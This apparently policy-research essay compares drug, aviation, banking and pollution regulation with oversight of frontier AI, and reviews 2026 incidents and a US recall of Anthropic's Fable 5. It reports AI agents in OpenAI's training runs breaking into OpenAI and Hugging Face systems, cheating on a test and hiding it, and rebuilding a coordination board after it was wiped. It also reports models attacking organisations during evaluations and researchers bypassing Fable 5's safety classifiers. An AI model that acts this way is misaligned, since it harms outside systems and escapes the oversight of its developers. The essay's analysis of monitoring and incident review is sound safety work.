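The reviewers had the same training in December as in June, so these results reflect motive and time pressure more than knowledge. They also complicate the usual claim that officials fear approvals more than refusals. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people judge drug agencies largely by how many drugs they approve, because that number is visible immediately while side effects may take years to appear. An AI regulator's bias might similarly depend on which number its minister or Congress looks at. The FDA receives 100 to 150 applications for new drugs a year and a frontier regulator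 would receive far fewer, so a December pile-up is less likely. But every frontier model has a launch date, and a reviewer who is still unsure the day before will be similarly tempted to approve it.

### Too strict for some diseases and too lax for others

Whether a regulator is too cautious depends on what each kind of error costs, and for drugs some researchers have tried to work this out. A standard trial allows a 2.5 percent chance that a drug with no effect will pass. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, asked which chance would do the least total harm for each of 25 deadly diseases. Their method has four steps:

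1. Estimate the harm from approving a useless drug. They assumed that such a drug has side effects, and used American data on injuries from medical treatment to rate them at 0.07, on a scale where 0 is no loss of health and 1 is death.
2. Estimate the harm from refusing a drug that works. This is the severity of the disease that stays untreated, which they calculated from the deaths and disability it causes.
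3. Add the harm done by the trial itself. A larger trial gives more people a drug that may be useless, and makes everyone else wait longer for one that may work.
4. Assume that half of all candidate drugs work, and find the trial size and pass mark that minimise the expected harm.

| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing a useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
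| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The usual 2.5 percent threshold is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lax for the other five, including breast cancer. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives similar ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer.

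Critics of the FDA quickly took up the result. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), from a free-market foundation, argues that the agency is far too conservative because the victims of a bad drug appear in the newspapers, while people who die for lack of a good one lie in an "invisible graveyard". This is the same bias as the over-cautious official's in the earlier example. The argument fits the figures for pancreatic cancer well but fits those for diabetes poorly. Montazerhodjat and Lo themselves call it "uninformed and vacuous" to criticise the regulator as too strict or too lax without saying how severe the disease is.

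The percentages depend heavily on the assumptions. Only the ratio between the two harms matters in the calculation, so doubling the assumed harm from side effects would lower the best figure for pancreatic cancer from 28 percent to between 10 and 15 percent. It would fall by the same amount if one candidate drug in three worked instead of one in two. The FDA has since drafted guidance on Bayesian statistics, the family of methods behind this analysis. Statisticians are still arguing about it, as Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek's *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials* (2026) shows.

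This research is about where to set the threshold, assuming an honest trial. It doesn't test the regulator's knowledge or motives. A legislature could try to set a threshold for frontier models in the same way, but it would have no trial that measures the danger and no table of severities. The case for leniency also depends on the same person bearing the risk and getting the benefit, which is often not true with AI. A patient with pancreatic cancer who tries a doubtful drug does both, but a person harmed by a cyberattack may never have used the model. The objection to a single standard still applies to AI, since access for a few hospitals or security teams could reasonably require less proof than release to everyone.

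### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

Government employees review drugs, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do much of its checking, because it could hardly hire enough engineers to examine every part of an airliner. At the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 people employed and paid by Boeing had authority to act for the FAA, and a few dozen FAA staff supervised them.

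The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically, and let it act on a single sensor's reading. In October 2018 a false reading triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and in March 2019 the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

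An international panel of aviation regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge for itself whether Boeing's work on it was adequate. In September 2020, the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that Boeing had assumed pilots would react to an unwanted activation within four seconds. In one of Boeing's own simulator tests, a pilot had needed more than ten seconds and considered the outcome catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this result. It also obtained a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, in which 39 percent of respondents reported possible undue pressure. In 2021, to settle a criminal charge, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

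People at Boeing knew the crucial facts and had reasons to keep quiet about them, and the FAA had handed over so much of the work that it didn't know what to ask. The regulator lost track of the system that mattered most, even in aviation, where Stein and colleagues found officials heavily involved at every stage.

But the FAA also judged badly after it knew about the problem. After the first crash, its staff estimated that without a fix the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let airlines keep flying the plane while Boeing rewrote the software, and 157 people died in a second crash. Most other major regulators then grounded the MAX before the FAA did. Letting it keep flying was a false approval by an official body that had the information, the legal power to ground the plane and nothing to gain from sales.

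Delegation also has a better record than this one aircraft suggests. *Certified Safe* counted only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and its publication in 2024, when there were more than ten million flights a year. The FAA delegated a great deal throughout that period. In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the company employees who act for it and to examine critical design features itself before delegating any of that work.

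Every new plane needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA took the routine task of issuing these certificates back from Boeing for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight, and the FAA limited how many MAXs Boeing could build. In late September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue certificates again for some MAXs and 787s, in alternate weeks. A government that lets AI developers do some of their own certification could copy that arrangement, because a regulator that still does half the certifying can compare its findings with the company's.

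An airliner's design stays much the same for decades, and thousands of flights a day provide evidence of whether it is safe. The FAA could therefore forecast 15 crashes from a single accident and what it knew of the fleet. A frontier developer may replace its model within months, and no comparable record exists for the gravest risks. But a regulator would have only a handful of models to follow, which should make it easier to keep track of each one.

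### Banks that measured their own risk

Banks must hold capital, money from their owners that can absorb losses. Until 2007, German banks generally had to hold the same amount against every company loan, 8 euros for each 100, however risky the borrower was. This crude rule gave them a reason to prefer risky borrowers, who pay more interest. The international Basel II rules then allowed banks to estimate each borrower's chance of default with their own statistical models, and to hold less capital against safer loans. The argument was that a bank knows its borrowers far better than any official does, and the same argument is now made for AI developers. Supervisors still had to approve each bank model.

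Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used German records of individual loans to compare the default rates banks predicted with the actual rates. Banks had moved to the new system one group of loans at a time, so a single bank often had some loans whose capital requirements depended on its own estimates and others under the fixed rule. An earlier version of the study found that actual default rates for loans under the new system were 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher than the banks' models had predicted, or five to ten more defaults per 1,000 loans. The gap was larger at banks that had more to gain from understating risk.

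The most telling detail is that banks charged higher interest on the loans made under the new system, so they seem to have known that these were riskier than their models indicated. The financial crisis began soon after the change and could have made a model built in good faith look too optimistic, but it hit both groups of loans and can't explain the higher interest rates.

The same bank, with the same staff and files, priced its loans for one level of risk and reported a lower one to its supervisor, so the gap mostly reflects motive. The supervisors did no better, since they had approved the models, though they could hardly have estimated every borrower's risk themselves. Behn and colleagues recommend simpler rules that leave less room for manipulation, but the old flat rule shows that simple rules also have drawbacks.

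A frontier developer faces the same temptation once its test results trigger expensive duties, because it could avoid those duties by choosing tests that understate what its model can do. A regulator might look for an equivalent to the interest rate, such as the precautions a developer takes when its own secrets are at risk. A company that tells officials a model is harmless but keeps it away from its own source code probably doubts that claim. But researchers caught the banks because borrowers default every month and those defaults are recorded, and no such record exists for a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet.

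### Paying auditors differently in Gujarat

In all these cases, researchers could only observe what regulators and companies did. The best evidence on motive comes from a randomised trial, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked for two years with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants must submit a yearly report by a private auditor whom they choose and pay.

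Gujarat's audit system worked badly despite respectable safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new licence every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant. Duflo and colleagues put the true share at 59 percent, so the auditors caught at most about one offender in eight.

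The trial covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. About half kept the old system, and the rest had a new one with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
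4. In the second year, auditors whose readings agreed best with the repeat readings earned more, up to 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 percent of auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, to about 6 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once also reported more honestly under the new one. They had the same skills and equipment under both, so incentives rather than knowledge must account for most of the difference.

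The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. These plants had the most to fear because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for extreme violations. Better information helped partly because the regulator had the power to act on it.

The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, since every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues think the changes support each other. For instance, higher pay without repeat readings would leave room for bribes, and repeat readings without random assignment would leave auditors with a reason to be lenient so that plants would hire them again. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. The regulator was also unusually willing. It approved the changes under study and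 joined the research team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. Whether the auditors told the truth also doesn't settle whether cleaner production was worth its cost to the plants.

Illinois's auditors and the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would also depend for their next contract on the developers they examine. Gujarat's experience suggests that rules against conflicts of interest achieve little while the inspected company chooses its inspector. Paying auditors from a central fund and assigning them at random would add little expense. AISI or CAISI could repeat a fifth of the tests. Government payments for accuracy would also discourage auditors from exaggerating dangers, which matters if mistaken refusals do serious harm.

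Assigning auditors at random would help less with frontier models, because the few competent firms would soon meet the same developers again. The larger difficulty is checking the auditors' results. An engineer can check a pollution auditor's reading by putting a probe in the same chimney ten days later. Testers can do something close to that for a model's skill at breaking into a network. They have no comparable way to measure the chance that a model escapes its developer's control, so even an honest auditor with the right incentives might report the wrong number.

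## What developers' own record shows

Unlike drug regulators, frontier developers have no long series of approvals and refusals for researchers to count. But in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic held back or stopped their own models several times without a legal order. They also overlooked dangers inside their own laboratories, in some cases for months. A company can make a bad decision about a danger because nobody yet has the necessary knowledge, because it pays too little attention to evidence it has, or because it understands the danger but has a motive to carry on. An external body can't supply the missing knowledge, but it might notice evidence that a busy company ignored, and it has less to gain from ignoring that evidence.

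### Models that developers held back

Anthropic recognised without outside pressure that Claude Mythos Preview could be very useful to hackers. In April 2026 it gave the model only to about 40 large technology companies, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*. It turned away other customers, evidently to reduce the danger, though nobody can prove that a general release would have caused serious harm.

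Anthropic did better at choosing who received Mythos than at protecting it. Days after the limited release, a small group from a private online forum reportedly got into the model through a system meant for Anthropic's outside vendors, and the company opened an investigation (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*). Anthropic seems to have paid too little attention to this route. A regulator might have asked how well the vendors' systems protected the model before agreeing to even a limited release, but one that tested only the model's abilities would also have missed the weakness.

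OpenAI stopped several times that year, each time after something had gone wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes a model trained for long tasks that a limited number of staff had been using. The staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests based on them. OpenAI had not known to test for these failures, and an external body running the same tests would also have passed the model. The people who worked with the model every day found the problem, which favours the developer's judgement, or at least the judgement of someone on site.

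In August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring, and it kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. The new monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff must then pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, Fortune (2026) reports. This rule is aimed at failures of attention, because engineers no longer decide whether an odd signal deserves a closer look.

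A few days earlier, Anthropic had argued that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held, citing its 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The two companies may both have been right, since their models and safeguards differed, but no outsider with authority had checked either judgement.

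OpenAI stopped again a month later. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, reports that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Stopping all that work for eleven days was expensive, and OpenAI deserves credit for it, but the August measures had evidently not been enough.

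Anthropic announced its most recent delay on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had moved pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no actual or suspected security incident prompted the decision. Anthropic mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. The delay was the company's own choice, unlike the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June, which the US government brought about. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical staff moved from making models more capable to working on alignment and similar projects. Even if they all went back after six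 weeks, that would be more than 11 person-years of extra safety work.

The delay does little to postpone dangerous capabilities. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates a median postponement of only two to three days, since Anthropic's other research continues (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

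Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to develop more capable ones. If it kept doing this as AI took over more of the research, the forecasters expect that AI research would be fully automated about two weeks later than otherwise, and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which they expect would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months.

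Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible and thinks making very advanced AI safe will take many years, so a six-week delay was unlikely to impress him. The delay could still be worthwhile if it makes the weights harder to steal, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic would stop for a year if its own test results warranted it.

### Evidence that nobody followed up

Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's training runs and cybersecurity tests broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. They also cheated in a test and tried to hide it. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who draw on a brief by a UN scientific panel, report that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July.

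For about two months, OpenAI had evidence that it did not understand, and an audit was enough to make sense of it. This was mainly a failure of attention, although lack of knowledge contributed. At one point OpenAI rebuilt the service that the agents were using and wiped the message board they had been using to coordinate. The agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting. Reluctance to investigate may also have contributed, because tracing odd traffic takes engineers away from the next model, but that is a guess.

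No regulator could have done better in May without someone already inside the company. AISI and CAISI test models but do not monitor company networks, and the European Commission could not enforce its rules until August.

Outsiders learned a great deal once OpenAI let them in. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces a statement by the independent evaluator METR. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days in total and focused on the week of 7 to 13 July. METR found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, rather than the one or two people had believed, and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*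 (2026).

Three people with good access therefore established the scale of the attack in about a week, but they already knew which week to study. An evaluator working in May would have had to find the important signal among everything else on the network, and OpenAI's own engineers had looked at that signal without recognising it.

Anthropic found similar incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed its own. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) traces its models' attacks on three organisations to tests that used an outside supplier's environment. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that were affected. Anthropic later reported a fourth incident.

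Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. An inspector who read 10,000 of the transcripts at random would have missed all six about 64 percent of the time. Anthropic had the evidence and the means to examine it, but nobody had thought to look. Once the company decided to search the whole collection, it found and published the incidents within nine days. The test environments came from a third party, so involving an outsider did not by itself protect against such incidents.

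A regulator that learned of one company's incident could order every other developer to search its records. In July, OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own without an order, so a regulator would have been most useful if OpenAI had kept quiet or Anthropic had ignored the news. METR has proposed that developers log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. According to The Decoder, METR had by then documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Each company sees mainly its own near misses, but an evaluator that works with several companies can notice that the same thing keeps happening.

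A lapse at Anthropic lasted much longer. In its August risk report, the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens what people ask a model or what it answers. The gap affected protection against chemical and biological misuse, and Anthropic had to revise its assessment of that risk for the worse, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). An external body would have had a better chance of finding this problem than with OpenAI's network traffic. If the gap affected models that customers were using, a tester could have sent them forbidden requests every month and checked the responses. The tester wouldn't have needed to know how the classifier worked, but would have had to try the right requests.

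### A speed-up that looked smaller in public

In its risk reports, Anthropic also estimates how much AI is accelerating its own research. When new models arrive faster, people have less time to check them, so the company treats a large enough acceleration as an early warning under its safety policy.

In the public version of the August report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2." It also gave METR a private version, which Brinsa (2026) compares with the public one in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the speed-up might plausibly have exceeded 2 already. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two"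 would have been more informative than "less than two."

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

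Anthropic wrote both versions, so lack of knowledge can't explain the difference between them, and the difference wasn't a simple oversight either. A company whose best estimate is just under a threshold has a reason to describe it as "under," much as German banks had a reason to report their loans as safer. That motive is therefore the most likely explanation, although Anthropic may have wanted to keep precise figures from competitors. The public wording matched the company's central estimate but left out the uncertainty, which in this case was the most important part.

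METR did better than Anthropic's public report, and it had been worried about the subject for months. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a review of the previous report, from February, had objected that Anthropic's argument did not account for how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it. An external body that saw only the published August report would probably have repeated the company's conclusion.

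The access that made the difference would cost a government little. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment from the company. That is a little over half a person-year, or about $185,000 at the Institute for Progress's figure of $350,000 per technical employee. Even CAISI could afford that, but it cannot require a developer to share its files.

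METR could not settle the question either. Its best estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. One of its measurements gives 1.9 when it uses only Anthropic's models and 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. A regulator enforcing a limit of twice the earlier pace would have found credible evidence both that Anthropic had exceeded it and that it had not.

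The public has to take much of this on trust. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, since a faster race is the danger under discussion, but the redactions also suit Anthropic commercially, and readers can't tell which motive mattered more.

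METR at least had the right to disclose that redactions had affected the evidence for its conclusions. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of another review, which examined how the company assessed the risk of misaligned models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change. METR had agreed to those terms before Anthropic promised evaluators wider access, and it expects different terms in future. An external reviewer is not a fully independent judge if the developer can suppress its findings, even if the developer behaves well.

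### Why a well-informed company might carry on

In September 2026, the heads of the largest developers said publicly that AI was improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. Amodei called for a slower pace in an essay, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right," and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction, if not every detail. In July, more than a thousand employees of frontier companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes every company as facing "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally.

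These people may know the risks better than anyone. Their argument is about motive, and a small example shows why more knowledge would not help. Suppose two companies agree that if both race ahead, there is a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe that would cost each of them 10. If both slow down, the chance falls to 10 percent. If only one does, it falls to 18 percent, and the racing company takes business worth 1.5 from the slower one. Each company's expected result is then:

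| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | −1.0 | −3.3 |
| Company races | −0.3 | −2.0 |

Each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and lose 2.0, although both would lose only 1.0 if they slowed down together. This happens even though neither has misjudged the risk. A company that bears only part of the loss also sets its release threshold too high.

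OpenAI's conduct that month fits the example. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company described how AI was speeding up its research, while its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, outlined the growing dangers and said he hoped the industry would slow down.

The pressure comes from investors as well as rivals. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic made agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. It will need to sell very capable models to pay for that, and since November it has also had public shareholders. Its lead is small too. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

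"None can slow down alone" is still an exaggeration. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in August and more of it for eleven days in September, and Anthropic delayed a major run by at least six weeks. Neither company seems to have lost its place at the frontier as a result. The claim is more plausible for a halt of many months, which no developer has tried. It is also convenient for a company that would prefer to continue. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for the race to slow down. Responding to an earlier Anthropic proposal for a coordinated slowdown, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

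Competition can also push companies towards caution. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that job candidates prefer responsible employers, so rivals copy good practices to recruit. His evidence is mostly his own experience of hiring, but one case supports him. In the September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic committed itself to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, and Altman then made the same commitment for OpenAI. However, letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice than falling behind, so this doesn't show that rivals would copy a long pause.

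If the companies describe their own position correctly, an external body could judge better than they can when to stop, even if it knows less. In the example, a regulator that made both companies slow down would leave each better off by 1.0, and it would need only a rough estimate of the risk. Developers cannot easily reach that result by agreement. Amodei writes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need the government's support. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

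Amodei now wants the US government to be able to block a model's training, internal use or release when the model poses an unacceptable risk. Lifland expects contested judgement calls and "many huge problems," but still prefers this to relying on companies to judge their own work in the public interest. An American regulator could end the race between American companies, but officials who fear losing the lead to China would also have a motive to let risky models through.

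### Failures that developers reported themselves

Most of this evidence against developers is public because developers published it or gave evaluators access. OpenAI announced the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic searched its own records and reported what it found. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, often a severe critic of AI companies, was grateful for Anthropic's August risk report. He writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company revealed alarming things "that it did not have to disclose," and that he would have expected mistakes at least as bad but not that the company would admit to all of them. A decision-maker that looks for its own errors and publishes them can correct them and lets others judge it. Government reviewers have been less open in some respects, because in June the US administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

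Mowshowitz adds the condition, though, that Anthropic is not silently leaving out the worst, which nobody outside the company can fully check. OpenAI's disclosures also came in stages. It still had not disclosed everything when it published its technical report on 26 August, five weeks after the first announcement, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. That attack might have become public anyway because it had a victim. A developer can much more easily stay silent about a failure that harms nobody outside the company, such as a gap in its safeguards.

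Counting published failures is therefore a bad way to compare developers. A company that had never searched its transcripts would have had nothing to report in July, and would have looked safer than Anthropic. If a regulator refused releases because of published incidents, companies would have a reason to search less. The regulator could weaken that incentive by punishing concealment more heavily than the incidents, and by requiring every developer to run the same searches.

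## The US government's use of a veto in 2026

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models that customers were already using and got OpenAI to postpone the general release of a third. These interventions are the closest thing so far to a direct test of an official veto, although the government's own testing office had little influence on them.

### An order that ruled out licences

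On 2 June, before either intervention, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary reviews of frontier models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which systems count as "covered frontier models," based on classified tests of their cyberattack capabilities. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Section 3(c) says that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

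The order doesn't mention CAISI. CAISI's parent institute advises on the design of the process, but the NSA's director doesn't have to consult the institute before designating a model. The tests also cover only cyberattacks, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping people make biological weapons would fall outside the scheme.

Soon after the signing, Just Security argued that Trump could not lawfully have gone further without a statute, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt to require permits. But ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export law to require a licence for two models.

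### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, which is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added classifiers that block requests for help with cyberattacks.

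Before the launch, the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past those safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Freifeld and Shepardson report in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that a person close to Anthropic said the government had approved the release.

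Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

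| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | Vetted Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | A small group of US organisations |
| 1 July | The general public | A set of US organisations |

Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, with conditions. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to tell it about malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic no longer needed a licence, but it was in much the same position as a company whose licence could be revoked.

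On the scale of powers from reports to recall, this was a recall, because Fable 5 was already on the market.

### Whether Fable 5 had added any danger

Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Amazon had got Fable 5 to do. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small, older Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one demonstration of an exploit.

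If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 took almost nothing away from an attacker. The Kimi result is particularly awkward for the government because Lutnick, in his letter, justified the controls by citing the risk that military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. Those agencies would have had little need for an American model to do what a Chinese one already did.

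Anthropic had an interest in this finding, since its best product was off the market. But Amazon and the government could both repeat the comparison, because they had access to Amazon's report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, backed Anthropic's position in an open letter two days after the order. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that the government put no similar control on GPT-5.5, although the same technique worked on it.

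The government still had a reasonable argument for acting quickly. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model underneath, so Fable 5's safeguards were what kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release. Officials had learned that somebody had got past those safeguards, and they may not have known what else the method could get the model to do. The flaws that Amazon's researchers found were minor, but a more determined attacker might have found worse ones.

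Anthropic thinks Amazon's method reached only harmless behaviour. Its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, and Anthropic had made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so someone who partly defeats the classifiers should reach harmless behaviour first. Anthropic distinguishes such minor cases from a narrow bypass, which gives access to one harmful ability, and a universal bypass, which gives access to a whole class of them. Nobody had found a universal bypass of Fable 5 by the end of June.

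A short suspension also needs much less evidence than a permanent refusal. In the earlier example, a safe release had a benefit of 1 and a harmful one a loss of 10, so refusing the model permanently would require a risk of at least 9 percent. If the benefit comes from a year of use, the 19-day suspension lost about 0.05 of it, and was worthwhile if it reduced the chance of serious harm by more than about half a percentage point. The actual loss was probably higher, because suddenly withdrawing a product disrupts its users more than launching it late. But even if the loss was three times as high, a reduction of about 1.5 percentage points would have been enough.

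So the officials didn't need to be sure that Fable 5 was dangerous, but they did need some reason to think that withdrawing it would reduce the danger. Withdrawal would hardly reduce it if attackers could get the same help from GPT-5.5, and a competent tester could probably have checked within days whether they could.

Anthropic also objected to the standard the order implied, arguing that every developer's safeguards have some narrow weakness, so no company could release a new model if finding one justified a recall. The objection is fair if any bypass is enough for a recall, but the government never stated its standard.

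### A stronger safeguard and its price

During the suspension, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 percent of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When that happens, the user gets an answer from Opus 4.8, a weaker model.

Anthropic does not say how often the new classifier blocks harmless requests, and the 99 percent figure means little without that rate. Suppose that 100 of every million coding requests use the technique, and that the classifier catches 99 of them but also blocks 1 percent of the others. It would block about 10,000 harmless requests, roughly a hundred for every real attempt. That might be acceptable if it prevents serious attacks, especially since the user still gets an answer. It is harder to justify if attackers could have gotten the same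 results from other models.

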